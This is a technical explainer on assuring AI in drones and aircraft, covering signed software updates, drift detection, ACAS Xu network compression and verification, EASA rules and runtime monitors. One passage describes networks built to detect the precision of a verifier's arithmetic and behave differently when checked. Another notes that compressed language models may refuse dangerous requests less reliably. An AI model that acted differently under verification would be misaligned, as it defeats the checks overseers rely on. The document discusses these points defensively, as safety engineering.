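If a manufacturer signs everything with a single key, anyone who steals it can send software to every device. TUF divides signing among four roles. Root keys, which the manufacturer should keep offline, determine which other keys are valid. The *targets* role signs the list of genuine files. The *snapshot* role signs a list of current versions, so that an attacker cannot combine files from different releases. The *timestamp* role signs a short-lived statement of what is newest. A role can also require several signatures. If it needs two of three keys, and each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least two being stolen is about 0.03%.

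To withdraw a stolen key, the manufacturer issues a new root file without it. A device that has missed five root files downloads all five and checks them in order, because each one is needed to verify the next. The device can therefore catch up after a long time offline. But until it receives those files, it will still accept software signed with the stolen key, for example from a memory stick.

Expiry dates limit this danger, but they cause problems for disconnected devices. A short expiry period may lead a device to reject a genuine update that took a month to arrive by ship, while a longer one extends the time a stolen key is useful. The device also needs a trustworthy clock to check the date. Many vehicles get their time from satellites, so spoofing could make an expired file look current.

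SUIT's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (2022) describes a closely related attack. Suppose a device has been offline since version 3, and the latest is version 7. An attacker supplies version 5, which has a genuine signature but a known security flaw, and it passes the version check because 5 is higher than 3. The document suggests showing the update's expiry date to the user, or checking with a trusted time server if the user might be the attacker. An unattended machine without a network connection can do neither, so its owner may have to restrict who can physically connect to it.

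Uptane, a system for securing car software updates, adds a second check. One repository holds the signed list of all genuine software, and its most important keys stay offline. A second repository, called the director, chooses the versions for each car based on what the car reports it has installed. The car's main computer accepts an update only if both repositories agree. Someone who steals only the director's keys can send cars the wrong genuine software but cannot introduce their own. The director also makes it convenient to release updates in stages, but it can choose well only for cars that report what they have installed.

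### Noticing that the surroundings have changed

Software can also become less reliable without being changed. A detector trained in summer may work poorly in snow, and a device on its own has no correct labels to measure its accuracy against. It can instead compare new sensor data with the training data, check for drops in the model's confidence, or check whether different sensors agree.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) developed the second of these ideas into a statistical test. The test compares confidence-related measures from a classifier's labelled test data with the same measures from new, unlabelled data to judge whether accuracy has probably fallen by more than a preset limit. It worked well in experiments with realistic changes in the data, such as satellite images from later years. This kind of test needs no network link once the reference measurements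 are on the device.

Detecting a drop in average confidence takes many images. For example, if confidence normally varies by 0.2 from image to image, the device has to average about 144 independent images before a drop of 0.05 stands out at three standard deviations. A camera running at 20 images a second takes that many in about seven seconds, but successive images are nearly identical, so the device may need minutes of varied scenery. It can still notice a change of season in that time, but the check is far too slow to save a drone that is about to stop its motors.

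The method also assumes that confidence falls when accuracy does. In unfamiliar surroundings, a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, just as a raindrop can produce a clean lidar echo. Comparing sensors that work in different ways protects better against a sudden fault, because a single pair of readings can reveal it. If the lidar height is zero and the barometric height is 66 m, at least one of them is wrong.

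### Learning on the device

A device that detects a change could try to adapt to it. Many navigation systems already do this in a limited way. For example, a drone's state estimator keeps adjusting its estimate of gyroscope bias, a single physical quantity that engineers can set limits on in advance. Adjusting thousands of weights in a neural network is much harder to control.

One common method, *test-time adaptation*, changes some of a model's weights as new data arrive, often to make its answers more confident. The data need no labels, but higher confidence doesn't guarantee better answers, and a model that learns from its own mistakes can become more confident in them. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran such methods for a long time on images whose distortions kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that had not adapted. Resetting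 the adapting model to its original state at regular intervals worked as well as or better than the more elaborate methods.

*BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for phones and other small devices, found that many recent methods perform poorly when they have few samples to learn from or have seen only some of the kinds of object they must recognise. A vehicle operating alone is often in that position. For example, after a month over snow, it has thousands of images of snow but none of the forest it will reach next.

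A drone that keeps learning in use is in effect receiving software updates that nobody has tested. Before release, engineers test one version and use its digest to verify that every device runs it. If 1,000 drones then learn separately, there are 1,000 versions, and a good record on one is weaker evidence about the others. Each drone may also lose an ability it no longer uses, such as recognising obstacles in rain after a dry summer. When one crashes, investigators can reproduce the fault only if the drone saved its weights from that moment.

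Some defences against a bad update can run on board. The device can keep the tested model in protected storage and train a copy. It can then run both on a small set of recorded, labelled cases and reject the copy if it does worse in any one condition, such as rain. With 500 cases at 50 milliseconds each, this takes 25 seconds per model, which is easily short enough to do while the vehicle is parked. But if only ten of those cases show rain, a copy that now fails on one rainy scene in ten still has about a 35% chance of passing.

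## ACAS Xu: shrinking a collision-avoidance system and proving what it does

Even a carefully chosen set of recorded test cases can miss a rare failure. If a neural network is small enough, engineers can instead prove a statement about every input in a chosen range. Researchers developed much of this method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

When an unmanned aircraft loses its link, it has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft and its remote pilot can't help, so its own computer has to choose a manoeuvre. It has little time, because two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 100 m/s, close a 5 km gap in 25 seconds. The only outside data the computer needs are measurements of the other aircraft's position and motion.

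### From a table to 45 networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how the system chooses its advice. Engineers first modelled encounters between aircraft mathematically. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes, to score every manoeuvre in every situation. The scores went into a large table. Seven quantities describe a situation:

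- the distance to the other aircraft
- its direction
- its heading relative to one's own
- one's own speed
- the other aircraft's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated in height
- the previous advice

The system gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second.

The full table took hundreds of gigabytes. The engineers removed entries where the scores changed smoothly, which left 120 million situations with five scores each. At four bytes per score, that is still 2.4 GB. A modern computer can hold this much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. To run on older certified computers, the table had to shrink to less than about 120 MB.

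Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network needed only 2.4 MB, and its best manoeuvre differed from the table's in 2% of situations. Decision trees, the best alternative they found, differed in more than 6% even at 100 MB. The two best scores are often close, so a small error can change the advice. To reduce such changes, the team trained the network with a larger penalty for errors that made the best manoeuvre look worse or another one look better. This raised the share of turn advice that matched the table from 72–74% to 90–94%.

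The network was small but took 50 times as long as looking up the table. The system may have to handle 30 other aircraft every second, and it checks several possible positions for each. The team therefore divided the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until height separation is lost. Only one network runs for each situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

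Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of units and produces five scores. Julian and colleagues' version has 45 units per layer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed a version with 50 per layer, or 300 in all. Each network in that version has 13,305 adjustable numbers, so the 45 networks together have about 600,000 and again take up 2.4 MB.

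Plots of the small networks' advice looked much like plots of the table's, but in simulation the networks had a 25% higher risk of a near collision than the table. One cause was a hand-written penalty that made the table's scores jump, which a small network reproduces badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to add it after the network ran. They also changed the training so that designers could still adjust the scores later.

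In 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the final networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. The difference is too small to show that the networks are safer, but the result is good evidence that compression did not make the system noticeably worse on average. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

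### How to prove something about a network

Even 10 million simulations leave gaps between the inputs they try. Formal verification covers those gaps by checking a *property*, a statement that the output meets some condition for every input in a given range. The software searches for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

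Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and standard methods can solve linear equations efficiently. The difficulty is that each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then passes the sum on if it is positive (the unit is "active") and otherwise outputs zero ("inactive"). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

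Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input *x* and two units:

first unit = max(0, x)

second unit = max(0, −x)

output = first unit + second unit

(They write that the output always equals the input, but by their own equations this is true only when *x* is zero or more. For a negative input, the output is −x.)

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 0.5, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.2. The first unit can reach 0.5 and the second can reach 1, so a quick estimate gives a limit of 1.5. That limit is too loose to prove the property, because the two units can't both be at their largest at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the state of each unit.

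| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | None, since *x* and −x can't both be positive | – | – |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No case exceeds 1.2, so the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the property had been that the output never exceeds 0.8, the second row would give a counterexample. For *x* = −0.9 the output is 0.9, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

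A practical verifier has to avoid most of the splits. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, starts with a trial solution that violates the rule for some units, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

### Ten properties, then and now

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu prototype. The table gives the results and the total computing time for the checks that finished.

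| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
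| 4. Never "clear of conflict" if it is directly ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. A strong right turn if it is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" if it is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Never a strong turn if the height separation is large | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. With large height separation after a weak left turn, either "clear of conflict" or the same turn | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
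| 9. A strong left turn for a nearby aircraft, even after a weak right turn | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" for a distant aircraft | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The finished checks took about ten days of computing. The counterexample to property 8 was useful because it confirmed a disagreement with the original table that the developers planned to fix by retraining. They decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable, since the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That is a reasonable explanation, but people judged the property to be wrong only after the networks had failed it, and verification can't show whether a property describes what its designers need.

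The same ten properties are now an easy benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 combinations of property and network within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47. The whole set therefore takes at most six hours on a rented machine with a graphics processor. One of the three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

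Networks that process camera images are still much harder to verify. In one test the tools had to prove that small changes to every pixel would not alter a classifier's answer. These networks had millions of adjustable numbers, and the best tool settled 80% of the cases within 100 seconds each. (The organisers of that test had removed some of the easiest cases.)

The permitted changes are also very small compared with those caused by bad weather. Another benchmark tests whether a classifier for indoor robots keeps its answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof is useful against faint interference, but it does not cover a robot turning a corner or a drone entering fog.

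Verifiers can have bugs too. Three of the 13 tools gave at least one invalid answer on the ACAS Xu problems, and a programming error had corrupted the counterexamples from one of them. Running the network easily exposes a bad counterexample, but a false proof is harder to catch if no other tool finds the counterexample. The competition therefore includes some problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

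### A correct answer can come too late

Property 3 is true, and breaking it would be alarming, but it covers only head-on encounters in which the other aircraft is between 457 and 549 m away and both are flying at more than 290 m/s. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. Even the strongest turn would move the aircraft less than 10 m sideways in that time, so the system's advice comes too late to do much good.

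Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore examined the whole loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and the network runs again a second later. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed that its sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They counted a case as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 152 m with no separation in height.

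Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. It divides all the possible near collisions into small groups, 1.27 million of them in the first attempt.
2. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and keeps only the ones where the advice would have led to the near collision.
4. It repeats this until no earlier positions remain or it reaches a point where the aircraft were still beyond the system's range of 18.5 km.
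5. If it reaches such a point, it replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed it. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast one came into range, but could not get away in time. This failure may be due more to the system's range than to the networks. In another, a slow aircraft was already moving out of the path of a fast one approaching from behind, but the network turned it back into that path, creating a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

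In a third case, Bak and Tran consider the way the inputs represent angles a strong candidate for the cause. The direction of an aircraft directly behind can be either −180 or 180 degrees. As the other aircraft passed directly behind, the input jumped from one value to the other, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision.

Random simulation would have found some of these problems, but not the more unusual ones. Each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height contained an average of 17 unsafe ones, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a very fast one. Over 150 million such encounters, the fastest endangered aircraft was flying at 138 m/s, whereas the backward search found a case at 269 m/s.

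Bak and Tran did prove one version safe, in which the networks always receive rounded inputs and the aircraft flies at 305 to 366 m/s, roughly the speed of sound. The proof took 32 minutes. With rounded inputs the networks behave like a large lookup table again, which makes them easier to check, but they still don't take up gigabytes. However, the speed range excludes most unmanned aircraft, and just below it, at 294 m/s, the original networks were unsafe. The proof also checks for near collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 700 m/s can cross the whole danger zone between checks.

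These results show that proofs about single answers can't replace a proof about the whole encounter. They apply to an early prototype, so they do not show that a later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe. Sasaki (2026) reports on a separate annual competition for tools that verify a network together with the machine it controls.

### Code around the network, rounding and false inputs

The deployed system also contains hand-written code that the ten properties don't cover. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu allows for sensor errors by considering several possible positions of the other aircraft and averaging the scores. Averaging can change the advice, for example when the other aircraft could be either slightly left or slightly right of straight ahead.

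| Possible position | Turn left | Clear of conflict | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Slightly right | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The network correctly recommends a turn for each position, but "clear of conflict" has the best average score across the positions. The designers' later adjustments to the scores may prevent this, but proving that each run of the network recommends a turn does not rule it out.

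Rounding causes a different gap, because proofs usually treat a network's numbers as exact, but a computer stores each one with a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The answer is 1 in the 64-bit format but 0 in the common 32-bit format, which can't store 16,777,217. The result can also depend on the order of the operations, which a graphics processor may change from one run to the next.

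Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding in their program meant its results were not strictly guaranteed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later presented a way to find inputs that prove two verifiers wrong. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested missed this.

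Such a network is a serious threat if it comes from an untrusted supplier. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when two scores are almost equal. A designer can guard against them by requiring the best score to win by a clear margin, or by using fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep the rounding error within a known limit.

Changing the arithmetic does not help if the inputs are false. If a sensor places an approaching aircraft 20 km away when it is 2 km away, the network may give the advice that its designers proved correct for 20 km, and the aircraft flies into danger even though the proof is valid. Detecting this requires checks during operation, such as comparing two independent sensors.

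### Compressing other networks

Engineers commonly shrink networks in three ways. *Quantisation* stores each number with fewer bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes the network a quarter of the size. (Bak and Tran use the same word for rounding a network's inputs.) *Pruning* removes connections that seem to matter little. *Distillation* trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Engineers made the ACAS Xu networks in much the same way, but trained them to imitate a table instead of a larger network.

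Julian and colleagues also tried pruning the network, repeatedly removing the 2% of connections with the smallest weights and retraining it. With 60% of the connections gone, the network disagreed with the table twice as often as before. At 80%, its advice had changed drastically. They cite earlier work in which image networks lost 90% of their connections without performing worse, so an amount of pruning that is safe for one network may seriously degrade another.

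The changes were also scattered across many situations, so they are easy to miss in a short test. A proof about the original network therefore doesn't carry over to the compressed one. For networks this small, engineers can rerun all the proofs after each change.

They can't yet do that for most networks that process camera images, so they have to rely on measurements. Ladner and colleagues describe networks for reading traffic signs that take quantisation to its limit by storing almost every weight as either +1 or −1. One has 1.8 million weights, which need about 0.2 MB instead of 7 MB. It identified 96% of German signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the test included only kinds of sign that also exist in Germany. There is no uncompressed version of the same network to compare with, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to quantisation.

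Fog, noise and blur can make compression more harmful because they bring a network's top scores closer together. Suppose compression can change the gap between the top two scores by up to 0.1. If the gap is smaller than that in 2% of clear images and 15% of foggy ones, compression can change at most those percentages of the answers. Engineers therefore need to compare the original and compressed networks separately in each kind of weather.

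A language model that runs offline needs a similar comparison. Its developers may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals depend on the same weights that compression alters. A compressed model can score almost as well as the original on general questions and still refuse less reliably, so developers should repeat the safety tests on the exact file that goes onto the device. A disconnected device has only the safeguards stored on it and can't use a server to check the model's answers, as an online service can.

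## Aviation rules and runtime monitors: what regulators ask of on-board AI

Engineers can prove statements about networks as small as those for ACAS Xu, but most networks that process camera images are still too large for such proofs. Aviation regulators therefore have to decide what other evidence they will accept. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA (2026) describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act.

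The proposal is not yet binding. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to them. The first proposal contains only general requirements. A second will connect them to the existing rules for each area of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said it would follow in 2026. EASA's plan for the work lists manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected.

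Under the rules for conventional flight software, engineers write down what the software must do, link each part of the code to a requirement, and test it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why this tracing fails for a neural network. A requirement such as "detect a runway from 3 km" leads to a training process and a set of weights, and nobody can say which weights fulfil it. The paper also argues that networks break the assumption that the same input gives the same output, but that is mostly untrue of a network whose weights no longer change.

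### Evidence about data

EASA wants evidence about data and performance to fill this gap. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that an organisation will have to define the operating conditions for each AI system and show that its data represent them. The organisation must also be able to trace the data's origin and keep the training and test sets independent. If frames from one flight end up in both sets, the network is tested on frames nearly identical to those it was trained on.

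A network generalises if it works about as well on new data as on the data it learned from. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's earlier guidance asks for limits on this that engineers can put a number on. A basic limit comes from a statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality. If a network gets a share *p* of *n* independent test images wrong, then with 99% confidence its true error rate is below:

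p + √(4.6 / 2n)

With 10,000 images and a measured error rate of 1%, the limit is about 2.5%. Engineers would need about 2.3 million images to shrink the margin from 1.5 percentage points to 0.1. The formula also assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images the network will process in use, so the limit may not hold in December for a detector tested on images from September.

A system that performs well on average can still be unsafe in some conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA's guidance calls for evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the operating conditions. One suggested method is to divide the conditions into boxes and check the data in each. The paper calls this a significant engineering hurdle. Dividing six conditions, such as height, speed and visibility, into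 ten steps each produces a million boxes, and doing the same with twelve produces a trillion. The method also can't reveal a condition that nobody listed, such as the texture of the ground under Ingenuity.

Once a system is in service, its operator will have to measure its performance, detect deviations and keep records. A vehicle that works out of contact cannot report any of this until it returns, and some vehicles, such as the submarine Ran, never return.

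EASA also rules out learning during operation in certified systems. Developers have to retrain the network elsewhere and release the result as a documented change. This prevents each drone in a fleet from running a different, untested version, but a cut-off drone cannot adapt to an unexpected change of season.

### The systems it leaves out

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention during operation. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only systems that learn from data by supervised or unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning and generative AI will be covered later.

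120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-rules blog, lists further exclusions, including any system whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in use, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact. In the proposal's scale, an "extremely improbable" hazard occurs less than once in a billion hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence through flight testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand drones flying day and night would take over 340 years to accumulate those hours. Excluding systems that could fail catastrophically is therefore reasonable while engineers have no better way to show that a large neural network is safe.

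The proposal therefore does not cover a drone whose AI chooses where to fly after the link is lost. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or Level 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B, where nobody can override the AI, before 2050. A drone that has lost its link is effectively at Level 3B, even if its designers intended a person to supervise it.

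Those dates are expectations, not legal limits, and EASA has started to address the gap. In June 2026, it released a draft of its technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations where the responsible person is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in August.

### Objections from pilots and researchers

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper with the international pilots' federation, calls for humans to keep full control in all operations.

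The association has good reason to be cautious, because an AI system outside its operating conditions may invent an answer without warning. A pilot can catch this on an airliner, but nobody can on a drone with no link, so a strict version of the pilots' principle would allow such a drone only its hand-written fallback. Many of EASA's own safeguards also need a person. For example, an explanation of the AI's decision is of little use during a flight if no one can receive it.

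Researchers' complaints are more practical. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) objects that EASA's guidelines tell developers to define operating conditions but don't explain how. The paper was submitted on the day EASA published the proposal, so its criticism concerns the earlier guidance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* addresses the proposal and finds no test in it of whether the document that governs an AI system is complete. It finds the same gap in ED-324, an industry standard for AI in aviation due in December 2026.

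Britain's approach is narrower. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* sets out a special condition, an extra requirement for cases that existing rules do not fit. The regulator found that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not deal adequately with machine learning.

### When the link or the position is lost

Drone law covers loss of the control link whether or not the drone uses AI. EU Regulation 2019/945 sets product standards for small drones. It requires those in classes C1 to C3 (up to 25 kg) to have a reliable and predictable method of recovering the link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the danger to other people. The manufacturer decides whether the drone returns, lands or does something else.

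For lost positioning, the regulation instead requires an alert. The function that warns these drones' pilots about restricted airspace must also alert them when the position is no longer good enough for it to work. The alert travels over the radio link, so the pilot will not receive it if jamming takes out both positioning and the link, and a spoofed drone may not send it.

In the United States, Part 107, the current rule for small drones, requires the pilot to check the control link before take-off and normally to keep the drone in sight. It does not prescribe what the drone does if the link fails. A new rule, Part 108, will cover routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule was still under review and that the FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue it. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for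 speedy rules*, transport official Pete Meachum said the final rule would closely follow what was already public, and attributed part of the delay to concern about tying the industry to a particular technology.

Under the proposed rule, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. Drones could then rely on broadcasts to avoid the aircraft that do. But the broadcast position normally comes from satellite navigation, so jamming could leave a drone without its own position and without reliable information about nearby aircraft at the same time. AVweb also mentions a US government audit that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

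### A simple guard for a complex controller

A manufacturer can also limit the damage an unproven network can do. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has four parts:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally steers the vehicle. Nobody has proved it safe.
2. A runtime monitor repeatedly checks whether the vehicle is still within safe limits.
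3. A simple fallback controller, which engineers have proved or tested thoroughly, can bring the vehicle to a safe state.
4. A switching rule determines when the fallback takes over and when the complex controller gets control back.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes the same arrangement under the name *run-time assurance*. The arrangement helps with certification because the last three parts are small enough for conventional methods. Developers can also retrain the network without proving the whole system safe again, as long as the monitor and fallback still suit the vehicle.

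The monitor needs to check whether the fallback could still prevent an accident if it took over now, not whether the network's decision is good. Engineers work out in advance the situations in which the fallback could do this, and the monitor has to switch to it before the vehicle leaves them. The monitor checks only the vehicle's current situation, whereas the proofs for ACAS Xu covered a whole range of inputs before any flight.

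### How early the monitor must act

Take a drone flying towards a wall at 15 m/s. Its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking. With *v* for speed, *t* for the delay and *a* for the braking rate, the distance needed is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

The drone covers 7.5 m during the delay and 22.5 m while braking, so the monitor must act while the wall is still at least 30 m away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can cover another 1.5 m between checks. The table shows how the 30 m figure changes as conditions get worse.

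| Condition | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30.0 m |
| A hot processor doubles the delay to 1 s | 15.0 m | 22.5 m | 37.5 m |
| True speed is 16.5 m/s, but the estimate is 15 m/s | 8.3 m | 27.2 m | 35.5 m |
| Braking reaches only 4 m/s² | 7.5 m | 28.1 m | 35.6 m |
| All three together | 16.5 m | 34.0 m | 50.5 m |

In the third row, a monitor that still uses the 30 m limit brakes too late, and the drone hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The rule is correct, but the speed estimate it uses is wrong. Designers therefore have to set the limit for the worst delay, speed error and braking they expect, which makes the drone more cautious on normal flights.

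The sensor's range also limits the safe speed. If fog reduces the distance at which the drone can detect a wall to 10 m, the drone has to slow to 7.8 m/s to stop in time, even with its normal delay and braking. A good monitor enforces this lower speed before any obstacle appears.

A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its fallback might be a turn. At 15 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the turn has a radius of about 40 m. With the half-second delay, the drone needs more than 47 m to avoid a wide wall ahead. Engineers have to recalculate the switching distance for each fallback.

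### A supervisor for a learned forest pilot

*Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a related design in Helsinki, where a 0.96 kg drone flew 60 m routes between trees without satellite positioning. A neural network compressed each depth image from a stereo camera into 128 numbers. Three more networks used these numbers and the drone's speed and attitude to estimate the chance of a collision for each of 256 possible movements.

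The team had seen the networks propose unsafe movements, especially in unfamiliar or crowded places. They added a hand-written supervisor that works in four steps:

1. It divides the distance image into a grid of directions.
2. It blocks a direction if enough of its pixels show something closer than a set minimum distance.
3. It also blocks neighbouring directions, to allow for the drone's width.
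4. It removes every movement towards a blocked direction, and the drone takes one of the remaining movements that the networks rate as safest.

If the drone needs 0.4 m of clearance on each side of its centre, a trunk 2 m away blocks about 11 degrees on either side, and a trunk 1 m away blocks about 22 degrees. Blocking movements this way differs from a full Simplex design because the networks still score the remaining movements and no second controller takes over. If the drone reaches a dead end, it stops and turns on the spot until it finds a way out.

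The table gives the results, with those of an earlier drone that used a laser scanner.

| System | Forest | Target speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original learned navigator | Difficult | 1.0 m/s | 5 of 15 |
| Same navigator, retrained | Difficult | 1.0 m/s | 8 of 15 |
| Improved system with supervisor | Difficult | 1.0 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| Improved system with supervisor | Difficult | 1.3 m/s | 15 of 15 |
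| Improved system with supervisor | Medium | 1.0 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| Improved system with supervisor | Very difficult | 1.0 m/s | 12 of 15 |
| Earlier drone with laser scanner | Difficult | 1.0 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| Earlier drone with laser scanner | Difficult | 2.0 m/s | 5 of 15 |

The improvement in the difficult forest is very unlikely to be due to luck. If the retrained and improved systems were equally reliable, there would be about a 0.3% chance of all seven failures being the retrained system's. But 15 successes in 15 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%. The improved system's 12 successes in the very difficult forest indicate how well it performs there, but they can't be used to measure improvement because no baseline flew there.

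The experiment also can't show how much the supervisor contributed, because the team changed several other things at once. They replaced the odometry, filled gaps in the distance images, trained the networks to keep further from obstacles, and raised the decision rate from 4 to 10 a second. Del Col and colleagues call the supervisor essential, but they did not fly the improved system without it or report how often it blocked a movement, either of which would have been a much better test.

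### When the monitor fails too

Del Col and colleagues say the supervisor gives a formal guarantee of safety. At most, this guarantee covers obstacles that appear in the distance image. In the very difficult forest, many branches were too thin for the stereo camera to measure reliably, and three flights ended early because the drone collided or could not continue safely. Neither the networks nor the supervisor can detect a branch that is missing from the image. The drone's odometry uses the same camera, so a camera fault can cause a common-cause failure that disables the navigator, the supervisor and the position estimate together. The team suggests adding colour images or a lightweight laser scanner, though a scanner would add weight and use more power.

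The same weakness affects a monitor that keeps a drone inside a permitted area. If the monitor uses the same satellite position as the autopilot, a spoofed drone can leave the area while the monitor still places it inside. The monitor needs a separate source of position, or at least a check of the satellite position against odometry. Running it on a separate computer would not help, because it would still receive the false position.

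The fallback may fail for the same reason as the main controller, as when a drone loses the position data it needs to return home. Designers can list what each fallback needs and have the monitor choose only among those whose inputs still work. They also have to check that the fallback ends in a safe state. Stopping a robotaxi, for example, may not be safe if the rest of its fleet has stopped too.

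Repeated switching between the network and the fallback can itself be a hazard. Suppose the drone from the earlier example reaches the 30 m limit and the fallback starts braking after only 0.1 seconds, although the limit allows for half a second. By the time the drone has slowed to 11 m/s, the wall is 18.1 m away and the limit has fallen to 17.6 m, so a naive switching rule gives control back to the network, which speeds up again. The drone then alternates between braking and accelerating as it approaches the wall. Each change also tilts the drone, which can blur the images that its odometry needs. Two controllers that are each stable can make a vehicle unstable if the switches come at the wrong moments, because each may let a disturbance grow briefly before damping it.

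The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to the main controller than for leaving it. For example, the monitor might hand control back only after the drone has kept 10 m to spare for three seconds. The forest drone had a similar problem within its planner, which sometimes switched repeatedly between planning a left turn and a right turn. Its software now counts these reversals and favours the current direction when they become too frequent.

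A cautious monitor also raises more false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and wrongly intervenes once in a million checks, each drone averages one false alarm about every 28 hours of flight. A thousand drones flying at once average one every 100 seconds. That rate is acceptable if the fallback is a brief slowdown, but not if it is an emergency landing in a city.
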